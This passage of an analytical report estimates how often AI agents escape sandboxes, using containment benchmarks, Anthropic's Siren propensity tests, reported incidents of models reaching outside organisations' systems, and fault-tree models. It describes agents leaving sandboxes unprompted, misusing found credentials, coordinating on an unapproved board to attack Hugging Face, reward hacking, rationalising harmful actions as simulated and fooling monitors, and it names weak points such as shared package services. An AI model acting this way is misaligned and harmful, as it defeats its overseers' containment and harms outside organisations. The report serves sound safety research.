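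With 100 million tokens, success rates rose to 100% on easy tasks but levelled off on harder ones. Marchand and colleagues attribute the plateau largely to sandbox crashes, so they don't treat it as evidence of a limit to capability. An agent that has crashed its sandbox can't use its remaining tokens.

### Hints

To separate finding a weakness from using it, Marchand and colleagues repeated the tests with a hint that identified the planted weakness. Below 100,000 tokens, the hints helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a great deal, which suggests that finding the weakness was the agents' main difficulty early on. With more tokens, hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

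If a hint only removes the need to search, then without hints Opus 4.5 found about half of the hard weaknesses it could exploit. GPT-5's results make this interpretation less certain. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 learns useful things about the system while searching, and that a hint makes it narrow its search too soon.

Hints can also hide differences between models. Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, a separate set of containment tests, includes seven containers with planted weaknesses. With hints, GPT-4o-mini and the much more capable GPT-5 breached the same five. Both failed on one of the others because the test system lacked files needed for the attack, so that failure is not evidence about either model's ability.

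The right success rate for estimating a layer's strength depends on what the attacker would know. The agents in SandboxEscapeBench had internet access but no search tool. An attacker who can look up published flaws in a particular software version may perform more like an agent given a hint.

### Agents that stop trying

GPT-5.2 had a success rate of 0.27, compared with about 0.50 for its predecessor, GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Another possible cause, based on their transcripts, is that it often gave up. In 92% of the failed runs they examined, GPT-5.2 stopped using its tools before it ran out of tokens. It refused 4 of the 18 tasks at the start, and it used refusal language at some point in about 46% of its runs.

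Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 never gave up in this way, so Haiku's low rate of 0.18 is better evidence of limited skill than GPT-5.2's 0.27. The researchers used a plain prompt and did not try to talk models out of refusing. A model that refuses under one prompt may continue under another, or after further training, even though the container is just as strong. If an agent gives up early, its success rate is best read as a lower limit on its ability.

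### Unplanned routes

During development, models reached the flag in four ways the researchers had not planned. Two used default login details the researchers had left in the virtual machine, and two used a kernel flaw other than the planted one. The researchers discovered these routes by checking the transcripts of successful runs, and then closed them. Without that check, the scoring would have counted all four as successes against the intended weakness, because the agent submitted the right flag.

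The default logins also provide a little evidence about how often containers have unintended weaknesses. Security specialists set up these systems to test containment and still left a way out. AISI cites one of the unplanned routes as an example of how easily gaps appear. The four routes do not give a general rate, however, since two existed only because the researchers had deliberately installed old kernels.

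### From a success rate to the strength of a layer

A success rate on SandboxEscapeBench is an estimate of

P(breach given a planted weakness, an instruction to escape and no monitoring)

This rate could be far too high as a forecast for ordinary deployments, where the agent usually has no instruction to escape and somebody may be watching. It may also be too low in other respects, because Marchand and colleagues used a simple agent and note that web search, lasting memory or better planning tools might improve its performance.

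The planted weakness is the hardest of these conditions to remove. Let r1, r2 and so on be an agent's success rates against each type of weakness, and let q1, q2 and so on be the chances that an operator's container has each of them. Let u be the chance that the agent gets out in some way that is not on the list, for example through a zero-day. If the agent tries to escape and nobody is watching, then

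P(breach) ≤ q1 × r1 + q2 × r2 + … + u

The benchmark supplies only the r values. A hypothetical operator might believe that a container has a 2% chance of a misconfiguration like those at grades 1 and 2, and a 10% chance of an unpatched flaw like those at grade 3. The two known terms then add up to about 6% with Opus 4.5's rates of 1.00 and 0.41, and about 11% with Mythos Preview's rates of 1.00 and 0.86. If the chance of an unpatched flaw is really 20%, the figure for Mythos Preview rises to about 19%.

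As an agent's success rate against a weakness approaches 1, the corresponding term approaches q, the probability that the weakness is present. A saturated benchmark can't improve the estimate for that type of weakness any further. The operator then needs evidence about the container itself, such as configuration checks and patch records, and some basis for estimating u, neither of which SandboxEscapeBench was designed to provide.

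The overall success rate is even harder to use because it depends on which weaknesses the researchers chose to include. Six of the 18 tasks are at grades 1 and 2. For a container with none of those six misconfigurations, the average over the other 12 tasks is more relevant. That average is 0.29 for Opus 4.5, compared with 0.52 over all 18 tasks, and 0.77 for Mythos Preview, compared with 0.84.

A test without a planted weakness would better measure what the operator wants to know. Inspect Evals includes one, a container with default settings, and reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to escape it even with help from the prompt. By the rule of three, a single failure is compatible with almost any breach probability. Inspect Evals also defines success more strictly than SandboxEscapeBench, because the agent must write a file outside the container rather than just read one.

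### Grading progress in stages

A captured flag shows only whether an agent got all the way out. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) also records how far it got. The target is V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly programs in Chrome, a browser with billions of users. V8 has its own sandbox, a containment layer that should stop an attacker who exploits a bug in the engine from reaching the rest of the browser's memory.

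Lee and Brumley gave nine models 41 known V8 bugs and the patch that fixed each one. Each model had three runs per bug, with up to 300 turns per run, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. They limited turns because a limit on cost or time would penalise models with high prices or slow servers. Programs, not an AI judge, checked for 16 separate achievements, grouped into five stages. For each of four models, the table shows the number of bugs on which the model reached each stage in at least one run. For the last stage, it counts only runs in which the agent executed its own code.

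| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Triggered the bug | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Gained some access outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran its own code | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The eight publicly available models would all have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test of the last stage, but their third-stage results ranged from 0 to 16 bugs. A defender can use such figures to see that a model is getting closer to a breach before it achieves one.

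The stages also give a rare estimate of a conditional probability for a real barrier, the chance that a model gets past the sandbox once it has some control inside it. Mythos Preview gained some control on 35 bugs and got past the sandbox on 21 of them (60%), while GPT-5.5 got past it on 2 of 13 (15%). Lee and Brumley describe Mythos Preview's chance at this step as essentially 1, but they consider only the 21 bugs on which it got past the sandbox, which makes the chance 1 by definition. The calculation should also include the 14 bugs on which it did not.

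On SandboxEscapeBench, more tokens steadily produced more breaches. But Lee and Brumley argue that on V8, most models stalled because of limits to their reasoning, and that more turns would not have helped much, since the failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. Some models stopped before they reached the limit, which weakens this evidence because it would produce the same pattern.

A second round of runs partly tested this by prompting agents to continue when they stopped or got stuck. GPT-5.5 then reached the third stage on 22 bugs instead of 13, but it got past the sandbox on only one. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the third stage on 8 bugs instead of 16, though technical failures ended many of its runs early. When GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's own command-line tool instead, it ran its own code on one bug, at a fifth of the average cost per run. Persistence and better tools do matter, but for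 GPT-5.5 they mattered much less at the sandbox than before it. The results may differ from SandboxEscapeBench's because that benchmark mixes easy and hard weaknesses, so an agent that tries harder can find something at every level, while every V8 bug leads to the same well-defended sandbox.

Mythos Preview's V8 runs cost $204 on average, so its 123 runs cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 bugs it used to run its own code. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for such a bug. The two sums are not fully comparable, because the benchmark fixes the version of V8 and a real attacker may not know which version the target is running. Lee and Brumley do not include reliability under such conditions in their scores, and they warn against treating the scores as the success rate of real attacks.

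## Escape rates when agents are not told to escape

Unlike the agents in SandboxEscapeBench, most working agents have no instruction to escape, but they may still leave a sandbox if something outside would help with their task. Anthropic has seen Claude models do this "helpfully", without anyone asking them to. The chance of it happening in a given run is

P(unprompted breach) = P(tries) × P(succeeds given that it tries)

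P(tries) is the agent's propensity. The formula is exact as long as "tries" covers every action that could take the agent outside, including those it takes without knowing it is crossing a boundary.

### Why neither factor belongs to the layer alone

An agent's propensity to escape depends on its training, its task and its instructions. It also depends on the layer, because an agent may use a gap it happens to notice but never search for a hidden one.

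The chance of success still depends on capability and effort, but no instruction sets how much effort the agent makes. An agent told to escape can use millions of tokens trying, while an agent that only needs a missing file may try one route, fail and return to its task. A success rate from SandboxEscapeBench may therefore overestimate how often unprompted attempts succeed, or underestimate it if agents mostly escape when they come across an easy route.

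Greater capability can lower one of the two factors while raising the other. Anthropic writes that its more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal.

Multiplying an agent's average propensity to attempt escape by its average success rate can give the wrong breach rate, even when both averages are accurate. Suppose half of an operator's containers have an easy weakness and the other half have none that the agent could use. An agent told to escape succeeds in 50% of all containers. When not told to escape, it notices the weakness and tries to use it in 40% of runs in the weak containers and never tries in the others, so its average propensity is 20%. Multiplying 20% by 50% gives 10%, but the real breach rate is 20% because every attempt happens in a container where it will succeed.

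### The Siren test

One way to measure an agent's propensity to escape is to make escape so easy that the result depends almost entirely on whether the agent tries. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. They gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and put something outside each sandbox that would help finish the task. Anthropic published the results on 24 November 2026.

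Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes Siren, which has 26 sandboxes of five types, from light separation between programs to full virtual machines. Each contains a misconfiguration or a published flaw that the researchers chose because it was easy to find. The tasks are ordinary system administration, and some are impossible to finish without leaving the sandbox. The bait outside is an important file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service. Added texts tempt the agent, for example by stressing urgency or asking for a thorough search, but none gives permission to leave. AI judges discarded any that did, as well as any that seemed unrealistic.

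The combinations produced more than 1,700 scenarios. All six models faced the same ones, according to Faisal's *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (2026). The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) explains that an agent that escaped landed in a second sandbox with no connection to the real world.

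Siren records whether the agent looked outside the sandbox or tried to reach something there, whether it used the bait, and whether it used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows. Anthropic calls the last of these misaligned use. In a typical case, the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, after concluding that its task allows this.

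Four recent models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) looked or reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios and misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6%. Two older models, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5, misused what they found in 12.7% and 25.8% of scenarios, respectively.

Neither measure is quite a breach rate, because the 21% to 32% figure includes failed attempts and the 0.6% to 1.6% figure leaves out agents that got outside and did nothing wrong there. The higher figure is more relevant to an operator whose main worry is that an agent will read a confidential file. News reports don't always distinguish the two. ETV Bharat, for example, gives the lower figure as the share of cases in which models "went rogue", which makes leaving the sandbox look much rarer than it was.

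The results for the Mythos models show that a rate like this depends little on the barrier. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, misuse fell from 25.8% to at most 1.6% in the same 26 sandboxes. Anthropic credits part of the fall to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but can't fully explain it. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* adds that Mythos 5.2's use of outside resources declined during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward.

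### The effect of stated rules

Anthropic then changed the instructions but not the sandboxes. It described the sandbox to the model and added six rules, which included bans on reading the host's files and using credentials unrelated to the task. The rules also told the agent to stop and say so if it needed access it didn't have. With these instructions, the models reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often, a reduction of up to 25 times.

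The six rules worked much better on some models than on others. Clubic reports that the recent models still went outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 did so in nearly a quarter. An operator who copied the rules without checking the model could misjudge the remaining rate by a factor of ten or more.

The wording of the task also mattered. According to Faisal, removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine, or that told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. If these figures are right, harmless-looking phrases that operators often write, such as "look everywhere", increase the rate more than deadlines and warnings do.

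Anthropic tried two other measures. The first, a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox, lowered how often agents reached outside it by 7 to 33 percentage points. The second was auto mode, a filter in Claude Code that checks each command before it runs. When the researchers replayed the episodes of misuse, auto mode blocked the first command aimed at the bait in 96% to 100% of cases. They had tuned the filter on the same episodes, so it may do worse on new ones. The replay covered only shell commands, and some of Claude Code's tools, including its file readers, bypass this check.

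With the rules, the reporting tools and the filter together, misuse fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. For two of the models, the completion rate on tasks that they could have finished inside the sandbox also fell by about nine percentage points.

The 1,700 scenarios are variations on 26 sandboxes, so the upper bound implied by a result of zero depends on how independent they are. If they were all independent, the rule of three would give a bound of about 0.18%. If all the scenarios in a sandbox tended to turn out the same way, there would be only 26 independent trials, and the bound would be about 11%. The right figure is somewhere between these two, before any allowance for the tuning of the filter.

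### Models that suspect a test

The Siren models often suspected they were being tested. The four recent models raised the possibility in their reasoning at rates ranging from 43% of scenarios to 67% for Sonnet 5.5, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. The models that behaved best were also the ones that most often suspected a test, and Anthropic says it can't tell whether suspicion made them more careful or training produced both traits.

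A rough calculation limits how much of the improvement suspicion could explain. Suppose a model never misuses the bait when it voices suspicion. A recent model with the highest misuse rate (1.6%) and the highest rate of suspicion (67%) would then have a misuse rate of 1.6 / 33, or about 5%, in scenarios where it voiced none. The same calculation for Mythos 5.1 gives at least 18%. The gap is still large, so voiced suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the models, but it could make the published rates too low by a factor of two or three. The calculation doesn't account for suspicion that a model never voices.

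Models may suspect they are being tested without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses separate audits in which Anthropic examined the models' internal states. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the auditors' tools linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic reports how common this awareness is but gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of its effect on behaviour. The same objection applies to Siren. The missing experiment would run the same scenarios with stronger and weaker signs of a test and compare escape rates.

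### From Siren to ordinary use

Anthropic warns that Siren's rates do not estimate how often escapes happen in real use. Every scenario has an easily found weakness and a reason to exploit it, and an ordinary run may have neither. Anthropic's summer 2026 study of agents that misbehave without being asked to has a similar limit, since Anthropic says it describes what researchers find when they actively look for misbehavior.

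An operator could still use Siren's rates as one factor in calculating the chance of a breach. In the previous section's example, a container had a 2% chance of an easy misconfiguration, which an agent told to escape always exploited. If the agent has no such orders and reaches outside in 32% of the runs in which it could, the chance of a breach by this route falls from 2% to 0.64%. If the agent is given stated rules and reaches outside in 2% of those runs, the chance is 0.04%. These are probably overestimates for this one kind of weakness, because Siren's tasks and texts give the agent more reason to reach outside than most real work would.

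The 0.64% is an average across containers with and without the misconfiguration. Because identical containers share any misconfiguration, an operator who used them for 1,000 runs would have a 98% chance of no breaches by this route and a 2% chance of about 320. Several hundred runs without a breach would be good evidence that the misconfiguration is absent, but only if the agents had reasons to look outside the container.

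### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Real escape frequencies have to come from records of real runs, and two AI companies have published some. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a zero-day vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment and had then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic searched its records of cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs, among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In each incident, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of an outside organisation.

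Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000. Counting incidents instead of runs gives about 2 in 100,000. The lower figure may be better, because four of the six runs were attempts at the same exercise and hit the same company, whose name happened to match that of the exercise's fictional target.

The models were instructed to break into a fictional target and were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models could reach the internet without breaching a barrier, so the six runs provide no evidence about how hard it is to get through a working one.

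Anthropic's July report contains some information about what a model does when there is no barrier, but it does not give the number of runs in which the connection was actually open, which is the denominator needed to calculate a rate. The rate would be 1 in 1,000 if the connection was open in 6,000 runs, but 1 in 10 if it was open in only 60. The figure of 4 in 100,000 combines the chance that someone misconfigured the environment with the chance that the model then attacked a real system, and nobody can separate the two without that count.

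A follow-up experiment suggests that the model's contribution can be large. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic describes a simulated exercise based on the most serious run, which involved Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these results, partly because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. An 80% rate in one situation is compatible with a rate of 4 in 100,000 across all runs if that situation is very rare.

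### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic's first search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This brought the total to seven runs.

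The fourth incident came from outside the 141,006, so seven in 141,006 would be the wrong rate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, the logs of helper agents and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

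Seven incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the rate from the July report. The rate fell because the new denominator included a vast number of transcripts in which such incidents were unlikely, not because models had become safer or sandboxes stronger. The unit also changed from runs to transcripts, and a single run may produce several transcripts when helper agents keep their own logs.

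The larger search found all four known incidents again, but this is only limited evidence that it is reliable. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also designed the larger search after it knew about these four, so they were a fairly easy test.

Detection can fail for reasons related to the behaviour itself. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning after a run for sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated claims to be in a simulation convinced the monitor too. Outsiders are not a dependable check either, since the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

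### What counts as trying

Anthropic said in its July report that Claude did not deliberately try to escape its test environment in any of the incidents. On that reading, there were no unprompted escape attempts in the 141,006 runs. If the runs were independent and the search missed nothing, the rule of three would put the rate below about 2 in 100,000.

The later assessment makes this harder to accept. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers restarted the run from various points and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not change its behaviour much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and says Anthropic should not have relied so heavily on the model's account of its beliefs.

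Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model stopped by itself once it realised it was attacking a real system, but it carried on in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck.

These runs count as escape attempts only if a model can try to leave without knowing that there is a boundary. An engineer who wants to predict damage should count all of them, because a model's false belief does not protect the organisation it affects. If the goal is instead to learn whether models set out to defeat containment, the engineer might count none. Both choices are defensible, but anyone who publishes a rate should state which one they used.

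*Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic found no case of a model breaking the boundary of its own sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. Anthropic did find misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. Counting these cases would raise the numerator of the escape rate again. Anthropic has since moved its high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation, so even a perfect count would describe a setup those sandboxes no longer use.

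AISI reported a separate incident in its own tests of Mythos 5, with internet access deliberately enabled. There was no network barrier to fail, so any rate from that test measures how the model behaves on an open network.

### Rates that cannot rank the barriers

In the OpenAI case, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

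The share is about 58%, but only among agents that used the board. The denominator excludes agents that OpenAI launched but that never found the board. If there had been 24,000 agents in total, for example, the share would be about 3%.

The table puts these rates side by side.

| Source of the rate | Event | Counted per | Rate | State of the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siren, recent models | Looked or reached outside | Scenario | 21–32% | Weakened on purpose |
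| Siren, recent models | Misused what was outside | Scenario | 0.6–1.6% | Weakened on purpose |
| Anthropic's first search | Accessed a real organisation's systems | Evaluation run | 4 in 100,000 | Open by mistake in the six runs |
| Anthropic's larger search | Accessed a real organisation's systems | Transcript | 1.5 in 100 million | Open by mistake in the seven runs |
| Simulated exercise, Mythos 5 | Willing to take a severely harmful action | Simulated run | About 80% | Simulated |
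| OpenAI's agents | Joined the attack on Hugging Face | Agent on the message board | About 58% | Broken through a zero-day |

The highest rate is more than 50 million times the lowest, but almost none of that spread reflects how strong the barriers are. The two lowest rates come from an internet connection left open by mistake. One of the highest comes from OpenAI's environment, which took a previously unknown vulnerability to break.

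A fair comparison of two barriers would change only the barrier and keep the same model, task, instructions, unit and definition of success. No two rows of the table do this. The two Siren rows come closest, but they describe different events in the same sandboxes, so they cannot be used to judge which sandbox is better.

### Seven hundred agents and one discovery

The agents in the Hugging Face attack were exchanging messages and files, and once one agent has found a way out and posted it, the others don't need to find it again. The 700 successes are therefore not a large sample of independent attempts. If 1,200 agents had acted independently, 700 successes would put each agent's chance of success between about 56% and 61%, with 95% confidence.

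Suppose that each agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovering a way out. If 1,200 such agents can't communicate, about one of them will get out on average. The chance that at least one makes the discovery is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. If the agents share a message board and 58% of them join in once the discovery is posted, there is a 30% chance of no breaches and a 70% chance of about 700.

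If each agent instead has a 1 in 10 chance of making the discovery alone, someone in the group is practically certain to make it, and again about 700 join. The barrier is then 100 times weaker against a lone agent, yet the likely result is the same. Seeing 700 agents outside favours the weaker barrier by a factor of only about 1.4 (100% against 70%). It is very little stronger as evidence about the barrier than seeing one agent outside.

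Statisticians describe this kind of dependence with a correlation ρ between members of a group, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always do the same thing. A group of n agents then carries roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent agents. For 1,200 agents, a correlation of only 0.01 reduces the effective number to about 92. A correlation of 0.1 reduces it to 10, and a correlation of 0.5 to 2. Nobody has published an estimate of ρ for the OpenAI agents, but with a shared board and tens of thousands of messages it was probably high.

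To estimate whether the environment would hold, the whole group is better treated as a single attacker that can spend a great deal of effort. That attacker succeeded in its only attempt, which gives a 95% interval from 2.5% to 100% for the chance that a similar group would break out of a similar environment.

The figure of 700 is more informative about propensity because each agent individually joined or stayed out, but the agents were still not independent. An agent that sees hundreds of others taking part may treat the attack as normal, or as part of the exercise, so the 58% may not apply to an agent that finds the same opening alone.

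Cutting off communication would remove only part of the dependence. In Anthropic's incidents, each Claude instance worked alone, and none tried to coordinate with another agent. Yet four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, because the same model was given the same exercise, which contained a misleading name. All four incidents came from evaluations built by one outside partner, so The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes them as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures. Seven runs from one partner are closer to one observation than to seven when estimating how often environments are left open.

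## Fault-tree estimates of a containment stack

Benchmarks measure single layers, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic are too few and too closely related to give an escape probability for a whole stack. An engineer can use a fault tree to calculate that probability from the probabilities of individual failures. Those inputs must come from elsewhere, but building the tree requires the engineer to write down how the failures combine. How they combine can change the result far more than a better estimate for any one layer would.

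### Building the tree

The engineer starts by defining the unwanted outcome, called the top event, as precisely as the attacker and the effort are defined. For a stack with a container, a virtual machine and a network filter, the top event could be "during one run, the agent sends data to an outside machine that the operator has not approved".

The engineer next asks what would have to happen for the top event to occur. If the agent has to breach all three layers, the engineer joins the three breaches with an AND gate, whose output occurs only if every input occurs. If any one of several events would be enough, the engineer uses an OR gate. The engineer breaks down each event in the same way until the remaining events are not worth splitting further. These are the basic events, and each needs a probability.

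Suppose the probability of a breach is 0.05 for the container, 0.02 for the virtual machine and 0.10 for the filter. If the breaches are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities, which gives 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. For an OR gate with two independent inputs of probability a and b, the output probability is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is close to a + b when both are small.

A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if, after removing any one event, the remaining events are not enough to cause the top event. This tree has one minimal cut set, which contains all three breaches.

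### A permitted way out

Agents often need to install software, so suppose the operator lets them use a shared package service that has its own connection to the internet. An agent that takes control of this service can send data out without breaching any of the three layers. If the chance of that is 0.01 per run, the tree needs an OR gate at the top, with the service on one side and the three breaches on the other:

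P(escape) = 1 − (1 − 0.0001) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.0101

The service makes an escape about a hundred times more likely. It is a minimal cut set by itself and accounts for about 99% of the total escape probability. The table shows what the operator would gain from different changes.

| Design | P(escape) |
|---|---|
| Three layers, no package service | 0.0001 |
| Package service added | 0.0101 |
| Package service, with a virtual machine ten times harder to breach | 0.0100 |
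| Package service ten times harder to compromise | 0.0011 |
| Package service moved behind the network filter | 0.0011 |

Strengthening the virtual machine barely lowers the estimated probability of escape. Moving the service behind the filter means the agent has to breach the filter as well, which lowers the probability as much as making the service ten times harder to compromise.

The incident at OpenAI had a similar structure. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test environment gave agents access to software packages through an internal service that many workloads shared. The service was supposed to reduce risk by removing the need for containers to contact public package sites directly, but it became the agents' main route to the internet. A diagram of the environment's defences could therefore have shown this route only as a barrier.

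The example doesn't exactly match what happened. In one run, an agent had already gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox when the network controls blocked it, and it then escaped through the package service. OpenAI's account doesn't establish that compromising the service would have been enough in every run.

The dates in the report also show why the basic event should be "the agent uses any flaw in the service" rather than "the agent uses the known flaw". OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July 2026, blocked the vulnerable parts and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. From 8 July, agents used a different, previously unknown flaw in the same kind of service. After the repair, an engineer could have set the probability of the narrower event close to zero, but the repair had much less effect on the probability of the broader one.

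### Shared causes inside the layers

A shared weakness can also be hidden inside the layers' own probabilities. Suppose that one administration tool configures the container, the virtual machine and the filter, and that an agent has a 0.01 chance of taking control of it. Write C, V and N for the original three breaches and T for control of the tool. Each layer now fails if its own flaw is used or if T occurs, so the top event is

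(C or T) and (V or T) and (N or T)

This simplifies to

T or (C and V and N)

Tests of each layer alone would give breach probabilities of about 0.06, 0.03 and 0.11, which multiply to about 0.0002. The true probability is again 0.0101, roughly fifty times higher. Unless the engineer simplifies the expression before multiplying, the calculation treats one tool as three independent ones. Four of the six isolation mechanisms in Anthropic's Cowork virtual machine likewise depend on one kernel. If an escape required defeating all six, an attacker could do so by controlling that kernel and defeating the other two.

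This works only for shared causes that the engineer can name. For the rest, reliability engineers use simpler models of common-cause failure, in which one fault or discovery defeats several components at once. The most basic is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failure probability p comes from causes that defeat the whole group, and that the remainder comes from causes that affect one component alone. For two layers with the same p, this gives approximately

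P(both breached) = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

Suppose two network filters each have a breach probability of 0.01, and β, the fraction of that probability due to shared causes, is 0.1. The probability that a shared cause breaches both filters is 0.001, and the probability that both are breached independently is 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, nearly eleven times the 0.0001 that multiplying the two breach probabilities gives. Even a β of 0.01 would roughly double that 0.0001.

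In this model, extra layers also have a limited effect. With β = 0.1, a third filter of the same kind lowers the probability of escape only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, and no number of further filters can bring it below 0.001. If the filters were independent, the third would make escape a hundred times less likely.

PTC's software manual page *Beta Factor Model* states the model's main assumption, that the common cause makes every component in the group fail. That assumption is too pessimistic if some causes would defeat only two of three layers. Models with more parameters, such as the alpha-factor model, allow for partial failures.

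Choosing the group also requires judgement. In nuclear risk models, the NRC groups components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause, usually because they are similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A container and a virtual machine have different designs, but the same team may configure both, and the same system may update them.

Nuclear analysts can estimate the shared fraction from pooled records of equipment failures. There seems to be no comparable database for containment layers, so an engineer who sets β at 0.1 is mostly guessing. Records of accidental failures might not be enough even if they existed, because an attacker may look for a fault that the layers share. The fraction of breaches that use a shared fault could then be much larger than the fraction of accidents that do. The attacker's capability is another common cause, and the fault tree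 does not include it.

### A simulated chain of failures

Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, built a model of this kind around the Hugging Face incident. In their five-stage chain, an incident reaches an outside organisation only if the agent takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score (reward hacking), escapes its assigned environment, obtains usable credentials or authority, keeps its access long enough to act, and avoids detection. In fault-tree terms, the five stages are inputs to one AND gate.

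Each stage's probability depends on inputs between 0 and 1, such as the agent's capability and the weakness of the isolation. For containment escape, the equation is

log-odds = −2.2 + 2.1 × capability + 1.4 × isolation weakness

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so every result converts to a probability between 0 and 1. Ozer and colleagues drew the inputs at random from distributions they had chosen, then simulated 100,000 runs for each of four configurations. The table shows which inputs affect each stage and the probabilities the equations give when every input is at its average.

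| Stage | Inputs | Weak controls | Layered controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Capability, reward pressure, task difficulty | 36% | 36% |
| Containment escape | Capability, isolation | 53% | 35% |
| Usable access | Capability, credentials | 46% | 25% |
| Persistence | Capability, monitoring | 32% | 21% |
| Detection failure | Monitoring, authorization | 75% | 33% |

In the full simulation, incidents occurred in 2.498% of runs with weak controls and 0.301% of runs with strong controls of all four kinds, a reduction of 88%. The incident rate was 1.868% with strong network isolation alone and 1.093% with strong monitoring alone.

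Ozer and colleagues state that the inputs are assumptions and that the percentages have meaning only within the model. The 95% interval for weak controls, 2.401% to 2.595%, accounts only for randomness in the simulation. More runs would narrow the interval but would not make the equations more accurate.

They compare their rates with an experiment by Denison and colleagues, in which models tampered with their own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.137%. They conclude that the two sets of figures do not differ by orders of magnitude. But the comparison gives the model very little support, because their rate with weak controls is about 18 times higher, more than one order of magnitude, and the experiment measured a different event.

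Some of the results follow from how Ozer and colleagues wrote the equations. At average capability, the chance of containment escape is 63% with the worst possible isolation and still 29% with perfect isolation, so in this model a network barrier can at best roughly halve the risk. Monitoring looks like the better investment partly because it affects two stages and isolation affects only one, so an operator should not choose between them on this evidence.

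Capability enters four of the five stages, so the stages are not independent. With weak controls and the other inputs at their averages, raising capability from 0.25 to 1 increases the chance of an incident from about 0.4% to 7.6%. Capability also had the highest correlation with incidents in the simulation, at 0.088, compared with 0.034 for weak monitoring and 0.013 for weak isolation. The equations may still understate its effect, because they omit capability from the detection stage and a more capable agent could be better at avoiding detection.

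Ozer and colleagues tested whether their findings depended on their choice of coefficients by generating 300 sets, each with every coefficient changed at random by up to 25% in either direction. Layered controls had the lowest incident rate and weak controls the highest in all 300 sets.

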